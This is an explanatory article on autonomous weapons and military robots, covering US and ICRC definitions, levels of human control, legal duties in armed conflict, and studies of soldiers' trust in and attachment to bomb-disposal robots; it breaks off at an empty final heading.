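# Autonomous weapons and military robots in the field: how soldiers work with them, bond with them and control them

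## What an autonomous weapon is and how people control military robots

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armed forces use on land, at sea and in the air. They carry supplies, clear bombs, bring back the wounded, scout and fire weapons. Soldiers steer many of them from a distance over a radio, cable or satellite link, and software does part of the steering or aiming on some. Autonomous weapons are the few that can find and strike a target with no further command from a person. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict them. The argument depends partly on how often the machines fail, how closely their supervisors watch them, and how soldiers come to feel about a machine they work with every day. Only use in the field can settle these questions.

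### Definitions and a disputed boundary

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that no definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. The one they name as the most commonly cited comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" with no further action from an operator. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. A person still switches the weapon on but no longer chooses what it hits.

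Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the current directive uses "operator" where the 2012 version used "human operator". This changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 the White House announced an order to update the directive (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026), so a larger revision may follow.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also explains how they work. After activation, the weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar reflection, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military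 vehicle. The ICRC (2026) has since added to its description that, as a result, the user cannot determine in advance whom or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. While the American definition describes a capability of the machine, the ICRC focuses more on what the user does not know, and bases most of its legal argument on this.

Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and both cover some old weapons. A landmine explodes when a person or vehicle triggers it, without anyone choosing the victim, so the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes them. Close-in defence guns on ships can select and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves while a sailor supervises. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under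 the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapons therefore has to decide what to do about equipment that navies and armies have owned for decades.

A harder dispute is over how precisely a person must choose the target before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. The Pentagon has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, for systems meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt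 for single tanks in the area, and whether the commander's approval of an attack on the formation covers this.

Software can also sift intelligence and propose targets long before any weapon is launched. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such decision-support tools. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

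### One robot, four degrees of control

Hepworth and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum. In practice, people divide the work with a machine in four main ways, which are easier to compare using an imaginary case. A platoon expecting an attack parks a tracked ground robot beside a road at night. The robot has a machine gun, an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radio. Its operator sits in a cellar two kilometres back. Shortly after three in the morning, a pickup truck comes round the bend with four people in it.

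Under remote operation, the operator does everything that takes judgement. She sees the truck on her screen, zooms in, decides whether the four are enemy soldiers, aims the gun and fires. The robot's software passes on her commands and perhaps steadies the barrel. If the enemy jams the radio, she cannot fire the gun, so the road is unguarded.

Software can scan a robot's camera picture all night while the operator minds perhaps three other robots. When a target such as a truck appears, the software draws a box around it and puts a request to fire on her screen. She looks at the picture and approves or refuses. If she approves, the gun tracks the truck and shoots within seconds. Her approval covers only that truck. A person who must approve each strike is "in the loop", and the robot is then roughly what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous.

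If the link fails before she has answered, the robot has to hold its fire. If it fails just after she has approved, the robot can finish its attack on the truck, because a person has already chosen that target, but it must not attack a second truck behind. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a machine with lost or degraded communications would not attack anything an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leads to much the same result. Under a further rule, which covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, a system must break off or get new input from the operator if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

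Under supervision with a veto, the robot fires unless its operator stops it. For example, the software selects a truck and a ten-second countdown starts on the operator's screen. She is "on the loop", and the Pentagon calls the robot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If she is away from the screen or busy with another robot, the gun fires at the truck without anyone having looked at it.

The designers must also decide in advance what a supervised robot does when it loses radio contact. If it holds its fire, an enemy can stop it from shooting by jamming the link, as easily as with a remotely operated robot. If it carries on, nobody can use the veto, and the robot becomes fully autonomous just when its operator knows least about what is happening on the road. The Pentagon's definition requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an attack even when the system fails.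 The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so a robot that kept shooting after its link was jammed would probably not qualify.

With full autonomy, the last human decision comes before the truck appears. At dusk the commander chooses the stretch of road, the hours of operation and a target profile, such as any vehicle moving towards the platoon, and switches the robot on. At three o'clock the sensor readings match the profile and the gun fires. The robot can do this without a radio link, which is a large part of its military appeal where jamming is heavy. But if the link is lost, nobody can update the robot when a village up the road is being evacuated.

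The same machine may be able to work in all four ways, and nothing on the outside shows which one is in use. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has advertised it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each attack. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that can select its own targets, but whose users choose not to let it, arguably fits both definitions.

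A Defense Department official added to the confusion by telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and it expressly covers weapons that attack without further operator input. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander's judgment when the weapon is activated may be enough to meet that standard.

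### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all four arrangements. The debate over autonomous weapons turns on three of its duties.

Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians, civilian property, or fighters who are out of action because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks likely to be excessive.

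The pickup truck is a difficult target under each of these rules. Unlike a tank, which is military by nature, a pickup is a civilian object that becomes a lawful target only while the enemy is using it, for instance to bring soldiers to the front. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike converted utility trucks could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. People are even harder to judge, because a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may give a sensor much the same readings as one about to fire. Proportionality depends on who else is near the truck when it is attacked and how much stopping it would matter to the battle at that point. The duty to cancel an attack is of little use if no one is watching and the radio link is down.

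These duties bind people, and with a fully autonomous weapon, people can only make the required judgements before switching it on. The ICRC therefore concludes that the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. In its view, the attack itself begins at activation. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts and ends, and it has a stake in the debate because it wants a new treaty on these weapons. Whichever view is right, the longer the robot stays on and the more road it covers, the less its commander can know at dusk about what it will shoot.

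Much existing practice avoids this problem. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can step in. Mines are the main exception, and anti-personnel mines did so much harm that most states banned them. A commander can easily judge in advance what a ship's gun will do when it fires at missiles over open sea, but not what the robot on the road will do. The duty of precaution may even leave some commanders no choice, because the ICRC holds that the law may require them to use another weapon or method if it is feasible and would allow a person to intervene and reduce civilian harm. A platoon with a working link and an operator awake in the cellar would then have to justify leaving her out of the decision.

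### Trust, bond and automation bias

Whether a person in or on the loop improves the decision depends on how that person regards the machine. *What Are We Measuring?* (Khan, 2026) distinguishes two attitudes that people often confuse in everyday talk about "trusting" a robot. Trust is a judgement that the robot will do its task reliably. It closely follows the robot's recent performance, and one bad failure can ruin it. A bond is an emotional attachment that develops slowly through repeated good experiences. A person who has bonded with a robot may, for example, be distressed when somebody takes it away.

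Trust in a robot and a bond with it can exist separately. People trust a robot vacuum cleaner that does its job but feel nothing for it, a state Khan calls functional. Khan calls it avoidance when trust and bond are both low, "symbiosis" when both are high, and dependence when the bond is strong but there is little trust. In one study that Khan cites, 18 of 19 families still had a reading-companion robot four years after it came into their homes, although the children had outgrown it, and the families described it as a member of the household. Khan objects that researchers commonly use questionnaires about reliability to measure how close people feel to robots, because such questionnaires would miss this kind of attachment.

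Khan supports the scheme with argument and examples, mostly from homes, schools and care. Khan knows of no long-term study that has recorded physical signs of bonding alongside a validated trust scale, so how far bonding and trust vary independently remains to be measured. The distinction is still useful for soldiers because the risks differ. A crew might be fond of a robot that breaks down every week, or trust their lives to one they would readily scrap. Fondness could make them reluctant to send the robot into danger, while misplaced trust could get them or someone else killed.

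Trust in a weapon also has more than one part. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychological research between performance trust, which is about whether a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which is about whether it is sincere and ethical. Wood's example is a targeting system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but takes no account of nearby civilians. An operator who has watched the roadside gun hit everything it aimed at has good grounds for performance trust but none for moral trust.

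Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Khan cites an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, although half of them had seen it perform poorly minutes before. The experiment was small and involved no weapons, so it doesn't show how often soldiers would make the same mistake. If the operator in the cellar approves the truck because the software has drawn a box around it, the software has in effect chosen the target, even though she is still in the loop.

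## Bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan were among the first soldiers to work with ground robots every day. A person steered these robots throughout, and they did not choose targets, so they barely raise the legal problems of the roadside gun. The teams' experience offers evidence about how soldiers come to regard a machine that takes risks in their place. This evidence comes from careful interviews and from much-repeated stories about robots that received medals and funerals.

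### What the robots did

Insurgents in both countries relied on improvised explosive devices, home-made bombs that they buried beside roads or hid in cars and houses. In 2007 these bombs caused more than 70 percent of American combat casualties in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, according to figures that Carpenter (2013) cites in *The Quiet Professional*, a doctoral dissertation on bomb-disposal technicians and their robots. US forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* puts the number at 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008.

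Soldiers' accounts mostly concern two tracked robots, Foster-Miller's TALON and iRobot's PackBot. They weighed 45 and 24 kilograms respectively, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*. Both had cameras and an arm. When a team found something suspicious, it stopped its truck at a distance, and one member drove the robot to the object by radio, watching the camera pictures on a screen. The operator could use the arm to pull a blasting cap out of the explosive or to set down a charge that would destroy the bomb where it lay. The science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons reported Foster-Miller's estimate that its robots had done about 20,000 explosive-removal jobs in the two wars.

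Operators controlled the robots remotely, with a few conveniences such as a button that folded the arm into a set position. At least one operator, whom Carpenter calls Omar (all her interviewees have pseudonyms), wanted no more automation than that. He had told engineers that a robot lying on its back should stay there until he ordered it to right itself.

Steering the robots was often difficult. Sarah, an Army specialist, described losing contact for two or three seconds and no longer knowing which way the robot was facing. Aaron, an Army sergeant, had seen robots spin in circles for no reason he could discover. The Army's own jammers partly caused these problems. Convoys carried them to stop insurgents from setting off bombs by radio, but they could also cut off contact with a robot. According to Strange Horizons, the Army largely scrapped an earlier model, the Vanguard, because it could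 not work under these conditions. An armed version of the TALON sometimes responded to a command as much as eight seconds late, until its developers made it ignore any command that did not arrive at once.

When a robot failed, somebody might have to walk to the bomb. University of Washington Magazine explains that this was usually the team leader, wearing a heavy protective suit, rather than the robot's driver. Jeremy, a team leader in the Army National Guard, told Carpenter that he sometimes had to go out just to fetch a stuck robot or untangle it from the tube that ran to an explosive charge. Insurgents often watched the teams at work, ready to detonate the bomb when someone came close, and some used bombs to lure technicians into a sniper's range. A team that lost its robot lost expensive equipment and its best means of keeping its members away from the next bomb, and the soldiers' affection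 for the robots is hard to separate from their need for that protection.

### Twenty-three interviews

Carpenter, a doctoral student in education at the University of Washington, had read press reports of soldiers bonding with their robots and wanted to hear about the relationship from the technicians themselves. Between March and August 2011 she looked for people who had served in the US military, trained with robots and worked with them in the field. She posted notices on Facebook and LinkedIn, wrote to members of ordnance companies, and left fliers in veterans' hospitals and in coffee shops near bases. Participants received $35.

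All 23 people Carpenter interviewed were bomb-disposal technicians, although the recruitment notices did not ask for that experience. This was because she started with a volunteer from the local bomb-disposal community and had the most success finding others by asking participants to introduce her. The 22 men and one woman were aged 22 to 49 and had served an average of 13 years. Fifteen were from the Army, five from the Air Force, two from the Navy and one from the Marine Corps.

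Carpenter met nine of them in person and spoke to fourteen over Skype, for about an hour each. They first answered a questionnaire of twelve questions on their education, military career and earlier experience of robots. For most of those who had any such experience, it came from toys and science fiction. They then had an interview of about forty minutes, with twelve set questions to which Carpenter could add follow-ups. She asked, for example, what an observer would see them doing with a robot during a day in the field, how they divided tasks with it, and how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. Both the questionnaire and the interview asked them to define a robot.

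Carpenter and a fellow doctoral student then separately labelled passages of the transcripts by topic, compared their labels and sorted them into themes. Two serving technicians checked the findings and broadly agreed with them. One of them, Jeremy, asked Carpenter to change his remark that "you always have problems" with robots to say that you can have them.

The technicians spoke of one another as family. They depended on talking constantly with their team before, during and after a job, and they rarely described anything like it with a robot. On the questionnaire, they all defined a robot as a tool, device, machine or something mechanical, but their stories about particular robots were less consistent.

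### Extension, mascot or companion

Carpenter found that operators described an emotional connection to a robot in three ways. The first was as an extension of themselves. David, an Army sergeant, called it an extension of his hands. Simon, a Marine with long experience, said that you could tell an operator's attitude from the way the robot worked. For Jed, a Navy senior chief, the ideal bomb-disposal robot was a complete remote-controlled copy of himself that could do everything he could without risking his body. A drawback of this identification was that some operators felt a robot's mechanical failures reflected badly on them, as Armstrong reported in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a University of Washington news article about the study.

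Others saw the robot as a mascot or an animal. Wade, an Army staff sergeant, named his Fido because it was like a dog. He kept it clean, charged its batteries and stowed it safely when the team wasn't using it. He said he looked after it as well as he did his team members, for the practical reason that if something happened to Fido, "it was your turn". Wade also remembered a colleague named Edison who wrote "Ed" on the arm of his own robot, making it both a mascot and a stand-in for its operator.

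The third group of stories treated the robot as something like a person. Brady, an Army sergeant, had a TALON named Elly and coaxed her aloud as "honey" while he worked at the controls. After an incident he would take her out of the truck and wash off the dirt. He described the robots as almost part of the family. Connor, another Army sergeant, named every robot he worked with. Towards the end of his tour his three-man team was sleeping in its truck five or six nights a week, outside the base. They could not leave the TALON outside, so it lay in the aisle between them, and the most junior man called it Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle at night. When a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team named other robots after film stars and musicians and put the choice to a vote. Connor told all this as a joke that had kept up morale. (The robots have pseudonyms too, so these are not their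 original names.)

Jed recalled that married men's robots were male and single men's were female, but he had known only two single operators, so this is weak evidence of a pattern. He also thought younger teams were more likely to name their robots. Armstrong adds that many technicians named robots after a celebrity or their current wife or girlfriend, and that some painted the name on the side.

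A name alone is weak evidence of a bond, since people also name boats, cars and rifles. Carpenter allows that calling a robot "she" may sometimes be just a convenient way of speaking, but her interviewees did not talk like this about their other everyday tools. Jed explained that a robot, unlike a hammer or a wrench, moves around "seemingly on its own" and does work that could have killed you. Small mechanical faults probably also make robots seem more like individuals. Mark Del Giorno, an engineer who built a much larger experimental vehicle for the Army, told Popular Science for *Robots Go to War* (2005) that he associated a personality with each of his machines, although he knew it came from something like slightly loose steering.

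Operators rely on the robot as a critical tool and know its limits, which frustrate them. They define it as a machine, yet also treat it as part of themselves, as a pet or as a person, and have no settled way of reconciling these attitudes. Carpenter calls this the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Jed shifted between these attitudes in a single answer about a robot that a bomb had destroyed. He said it had "given its life to save you", then corrected himself and called it just a machine and a tool, but a moment later added, "Poor little fella."

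The name is a useful description of how these people talked, but Carpenter did not measure how strong the feelings were or count how many of the 23 interviewees had them. The most vivid evidence comes from a handful of men, and much of it from Jed alone. He had sat on a military committee that reviewed equipment, so he had thought more than most about what robots should be like. Several interviewees rejected the idea of attachment. Aaron said that if his team felt anything towards a robot, it was anger and frustration. Rashad said they used robots because robots were expendable.

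Khan's distinction between trust and a bond helps sort these answers. Jed had both, since he called the robot an extremely capable tool that you could rely on and admitted to affection for it. Aaron had little of either. Brady trusted his robots to save lives and was fond of them, but he knew each one's faults. None of the five men with the warmest stories described loving a robot he could not rely on. Such a case would be the clearest proof that a bond can survive without trust in this kind of work.

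### Anger, relief and some grief

Jed gave the fullest account of losing a robot. He was angry, first of all, that somebody had blown it up. The team now had less equipment, and he was one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He felt a little melancholy about the machine, but also happy that the bomb had hit it and not the team. Most of these feelings would make sense after losing any vital equipment. The melancholy suggests a bond, though Jed treated it lightly.

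Ben, an Air Force staff sergeant, also remembered "a sense of loss" but said it was nowhere near what he would feel about a wounded friend. He told Carpenter about another technician in Iraq whose robot was destroyed when the bomb it was working on went off. The team brought the pieces back to base, and the next day a sign stood outside with the operator's name on it and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" In Ben's version, the sign was colleagues teasing the operator. University of Washington Magazine published what is probably the same story, but in that version a soldier who had worked with a robot for a long time mourned it by putting a sign reading "why me" on its remains.

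### Did attachment change decisions?

Carpenter reports that her interviewees said the danger to a robot did not affect their decisions about sending it in. This is the study's most important finding for anyone worried about bonds with military robots, but it is also the one with the least evidence.

None of Carpenter's twelve set interview questions was about such decisions. She raised the matter in follow-up questions and does not say how many people answered them. The clearest answer she prints is Brady's, which begins "yes and no". He said he would much rather lose a robot than send a person in a protective suit to pull on something that might explode. He also did not think he would really miss a particular robot, since the team had spares. But each robot had its own quirks, such as tighter or looser controls, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another.

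Brady, who called his robot "honey", admitted some reluctance to lose it and gave a practical reason. That may have been his real motive. An operator works faster and more safely with a machine whose quirks he knows, and sparing it for the next job can be good judgement. But those quirks may also have made the robot seem to have a personality. An observer could not have told whether practicality or attachment made Brady hesitate, and Brady might not have known either.

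There are other reasons to be cautious about what the technicians said. Their training and culture emphasise emotional control, and many of them described setting fear aside until a job was over. Saying that fondness for a robot had influenced a decision would come close to admitting that they had put a colleague at risk. They had also volunteered, often through one another, so they may have shared opinions that other technicians did not. Some of the bias could run the other way, because Carpenter told participants that she was studying "human-robot teams", which may have encouraged them to describe robots as team-mates.

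The choice Brady described is also an easy one, because nearly anyone would send a machine in place of a friend, however much they liked the machine. Attachment is more likely to matter when the stakes are less obvious, such as when an operator must decide whether to risk the robot on a second attempt or how far to go to get it back. The Oklahoma Gazette, drawing on an interview by the website LiveScience, reported that P. W. Singer, who wrote a 2009 book on military robots, told of a soldier who crossed about fifty metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. If the account is accurate, the soldier went into danger to recover a machine meant to keep people out of it. That does not establish attachment as the motive, because a team needs its robot for the next bomb regardless of how anyone feels about it.

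A larger survey was also inconclusive. According to Carpenter's summary, Kolb surveyed 746 soldiers online for a 2012 dissertation and did not find proof that soldiers became emotionally attached to robots in combat, though the stress of combat might help a bond form.

Carpenter acknowledged that she could not watch the teams at work, that her sample was too small to compare the services, and that some willing participants deployed before she could interview them. She also could not tell whether the technicians' shared attitudes came from their training or from the sort of person who chooses bomb disposal. She wrote that her findings indicate "relationships, not empirical certainties", and that she had less information on whether these relationships influenced decisions.

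The publicity in 2013 was less careful. In Armstrong's article, Carpenter says that emotional attachment to something "will affect your decision-making", but the article also reports that the soldiers had told her the opposite. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) presented the possibility in its headline as her conclusion. Her concern is reasonable, particularly about future robots that look like people or animals, but her interviews did not show that attachment had changed a decision. To find out whether it does, researchers have to observe what people do with a robot they like, which is easier in a laboratory than in a war zone.

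### Funerals, medals and a stopped test

Several famous stories seem to show much stronger feelings than Carpenter's interviews do, though some are much better documented than others.

The best-supported story concerns Scooby Doo, a robot made by iRobot, the maker of the PackBot. In May 2006 iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, told a technology conference that soldiers had grieved when a bomb destroyed the robot after 35 successful missions. He said one of them had begged the repair technicians to fix it because it had saved his life. Rothstein (2006) reported the speech for Reuters in *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots*. Singer later photographed the wreck at iRobot's offices and added in his captions that the soldiers kept count of its missions and that the one who brought it in did not want a replacement. A later version in the Oklahoma Gazette added that the soldier had tears in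 his eyes. The robot certainly existed and was destroyed by a bomb. The account of the soldier's plea comes from Angle, who had a commercial reason to tell it because his company sold the robot, but it fits well with what Jed and Brady said.

Medals for robots go back at least to 2007, when the Washington Post reported on robots that soldiers had nominated for decorations. Strange Horizons retells one case from that report, in which the 737th Ordnance Company promoted its TALON to staff sergeant and "Sgt. Talon" received three Purple Hearts, the medal for American service members wounded or killed by an enemy. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) calls such promotions "honorary", puts the Purple Hearts in quotation marks, and attributes both to the soldiers. Most likely, units really did this out of a mixture of affection and humour, and the medals were not official awards.

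The account of the most elaborate funeral comes from a weaker source, an anonymous Reddit user called mastersterling. He wrote that some soldiers he had worked with lost a MARCBOT, a small robot for inspecting suspected bombs. He said they gave it a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star and buried it at Taji with a 21-gun salute, which upset some people. University of Washington Magazine quotes the comment but wrongly places Taji, which is in Iraq, in Tajikistan. PBS NewsHour added the salute to its article of 18 September 2013 and credited the Reddit user. Five days later, The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* opened by stating as fact that robots, in the plural, had received Purple Hearts and 21-gun salutes.

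Some independent evidence supports a funeral of some kind. Singer spoke of one several years before the Reddit comment, and Carpenter told Armstrong that technicians would say they had held a funeral for a robot. The passages about lost robots in Carpenter's dissertation describe Ben's sign but no burial. It is quite plausible that soldiers held mock funerals, and perhaps some that were partly serious. The only source for the medals and the salute at Taji is one person's unverified memory.

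Mark Tilden, a robotics physicist, built a many-legged robot about a metre and a half long that was designed to clear mines by setting them off and then carry on with its remaining legs. During a demonstration, it was dragging itself forward on its one remaining, charred leg when an Army colonel ordered the test stopped because he found it inhumane. The Washington Post reported the story in 2007, and it soon spread to blogs. One post, *Army general shows compassion for robots* (2008), calls the colonel a general in its title and speculates that he had seen too much real combat to watch the test.

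This is the only story here in which pity for a machine clearly changed an order. It is also among the hardest to check, because the accounts name the robot's inventor but not the colonel. Only a record of the test or the colonel's own account could establish whether he was distressed, half joking or satisfied that he had seen enough.

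## Experiments on whether attachment to a robot changes decisions

Carpenter's interviewees said that fondness for a robot did not affect when they sent it into danger, but she could not watch them decide. In a laboratory, researchers can give some people a robot with a name or personality and others a plain one, then compare what they do. Most of these experiments used students or volunteers, and few of the tasks resembled war.

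### A simulated robot worth sparing

The experiment closest to military practice came from James Wen and others at the US Air Force Academy, working with Mark Billinghurst of the University of South Australia. Earlier researchers had mostly measured empathy for a robot once, at the end of a session. *Band of brothers and bolts* (Wen, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) examined whether empathy changed what people did while they were still working with the robot. The preliminary results suggested that it could, perhaps enough to affect whether someone completed a mission.

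A University of South Australia press release (2019) describes a simulation in which participants carried out a range of tasks, some with a personified robot and others with a robot that had no personality. Teams with the personified robot were 12 percent less likely to put it at risk of destruction. They did more of the work themselves instead and were willing to take more personal risks. People who held the robot back worked harder and so achieved about as much overall as those who used it.

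This is some evidence against what Carpenter's technicians said, but the size of the effect is unclear. The release does not give the sample size or how often the other teams risked their robot. If they did so half the time, "12 percent less likely" could mean 44 percent of the time, if the drop is relative, or 38 percent, if it is in percentage points. The release draws conclusions about soldiers but calls the people in the experiment only "participants", so it is unclear whether they were Air Force cadets.

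Billinghurst warned that such hesitation could endanger military personnel. In the simulation, people who spared the robot had to do extra work and take some imaginary risk. A bomb-disposal team that spared its robot might have to walk to the bomb. That is much more dangerous, but the danger also gives soldiers a far stronger reason to send the robot.

### Robots on one's own team

People may protect a robot just because it is on their side. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, tested this with 81 students at New Mexico State University. Four at a time, they formed two teams, each with two students and two robots, and competed to guess the prices of items such as couches and watches. After each round, the computer appeared to choose a random member of the winning team to decide how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear. Each player had to get a different volume,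 between 80 and 135 decibels, and a chart marked 120 as the threshold of pain. Fraune had rigged the game, and nobody heard anything above 100 decibels.

Some students played with Naos, small humanoid robots that greeted them in English. Others played with iRobot Creates, which have the round body of a Roomba vacuum cleaner and only beeped. In both versions, students gave softer blasts to the robots on their own team than to the human opponents. A player's team had a much larger effect on the volume than whether the player was a human or a robot. (Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.59 for team and 0.18 for human versus robot.)

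Affection does not explain this well. Students who played with the beeping robots reported feeling less positive about the robots on their own team than about the human opponents (3.05 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale), yet they gave the opponents the louder noise. Across both versions, students tended to give softer blasts to robot team-mates they found useful or saw as part of the group, though these correlations were modest. So people can protect a robot out of loyalty to the team, or because it is useful, without the fondness Brady felt for Elly.

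The design of the game limits what these results show about soldiers. Students had to give each player a different volume of noise, so they may have hurt opponents only because they could not spare everyone. Fraune had also told them that the robots found the noise about as unpleasant as people did, whereas a soldier knows that a TALON feels nothing. Most importantly, a bomb-disposal team usually has to choose between its robot and one of its own members, and the students treated human team-mates better than robot ones. The results are more worrying for people outside the team, such as civilians, although the outsiders in this game were rivals.

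Fraune mentions as background that military squads who bonded with bomb-disposal robots hesitated to send them into danger. Carpenter's interviewees reported the opposite.

*Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (2021), by de Jong, Hortensius and colleagues, reports that people's feelings about a player's wins and losses also depend on whether that player is on their team. Volunteers in Britain played an online reaction-time game in pairs against another pair, and after each round rated how good and how bad every player's result made them feel. The other players were computer programs. In one experiment, 87 people took turns playing with and against a supposed human and two Cozmos, toy robots with a mechanical look. In another, 93 people did the same with two more humanlike robots, Naos, in place of the Cozmos. Participants felt better when a team-mate won than when an opponent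 did, and they enjoyed seeing opponents lose. These feelings varied consistently with how strongly people identified with their team, but not with how humanlike the players were. The researchers had expected the feelings to be strongest towards humans and weakest towards Cozmos.

However, participants won whenever a team-mate won, and the fastest teams could earn a £20 bonus. Some of what the researchers counted as empathy was probably just pleasure at winning. Participants also never had to give anything up for a robot, so the experiments don't show whether these feelings would change a decision.

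### Hesitating to hit a robot

Another method is to tell people to hit a robot and time how long they take. Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, did this with 101 people and the Hexbug Nano, a toy robot that looks like an insect. Participants watched the toy, which was either moving or still, and then an experimenter handed them a mallet and told them to strike it. Some had first read that it was called Frank, that he was friendly but easily distracted, and that his favourite colour was red. Others had read about the unnamed object's recent wanderings around the laboratory, and the rest had read nothing.

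People with no story waited 3.5 seconds on average. Those who had read about Frank waited 5.4 seconds, and those who had read the other story waited 6.1. Both differences from the group without a story only just reached statistical significance. The effect was clearest when the toy lay still: people waited 2.6 seconds without a story and 6.5 with one. The researchers had expected people to hesitate more over a moving robot, but movement by itself made no significant difference.

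Participants also filled in a questionnaire on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. High scorers waited 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for low scorers. Darling and colleagues took this as a sign that empathy caused at least some of the delay, since reluctance to break something valuable would not depend on how compassionate a person was.

Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people why they had hesitated to hit a robot. Participants in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, before an experimenter handed them a mallet and told them to hit the robot hard once. The experimenter stopped anyone who stood up to do so. In 65 interviews, some people described a connection with the robot, but participants also mentioned its cost, their disbelief at the mallet, the experimenter's authority and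 the time they needed to understand the instruction. A delay of two or three seconds is therefore weak evidence of a bond, and people who hesitate may still strike.

A robot's appearance may matter more to people who only watch. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), participants watched videos of people mistreating three robots, and felt more empathy the more human the robot looked. Many viewed the least human one, a six-legged "spider", in technical terms. One thought the people in the video were checking whether it had "adapted to having shorter legs", much like the mine-clearing test that an Army colonel reportedly stopped as inhumane. But many also felt some pity for the spider, and often called their reaction surprising or illogical.

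These viewers had no team and nothing to win. Fraune suggests that competition between teams mattered so much in her game that human likeness could make little difference. The same may be true of soldiers, whose robots are clearly on their side and rarely look human.

### Saving the robot or the people

Sari Nijssen and colleagues asked people to imagine a group in mortal danger whom they could save only by sacrificing one individual, either a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot. According to the summary in *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023), people were less willing to sacrifice an individual described in human terms, whatever it looked like. These descriptions gave robots thoughts, pain and emotions of their own, according to a Radboud University release, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019).

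The participants were less willing to sacrifice such a robot, but this does not mean that most refused. The people they could save were also imaginary and anonymous, whereas a soldier would more often be choosing between a robot and a friend. Bomb-disposal teams are not given a written account of their robot's inner life either. They make up the story themselves, as Connor's team did with Danielle.

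Schömbs and colleagues doubted that scenarios of sacrifice and destruction reveal much about ordinary work with robots, so they tested a calmer scenario. In their online experiment, 180 people completed a task by following instructions from either Pepper or an industrial robot called Panda. Half the participants read that the robot was called Charlie, liked helping people and had recently enjoyed board games with his robot friends. The others read a technical description. Afterwards, participants could sign a petition or a guestbook for the robot, or leave.

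Neither the robot's appearance nor its description had a significant effect on empathy or on what people chose. An exploratory analysis suggested that a person's tendency to see human traits in things might matter more. Schömbs and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people donated more money for a robot after reading a technical description than after reading a humanlike one, possibly because the technical version made the need for a repair clearer. A friendly biography can therefore make people protect a robot in some situations but have no effect, or the opposite effect, in others.

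### From the laboratory to combat

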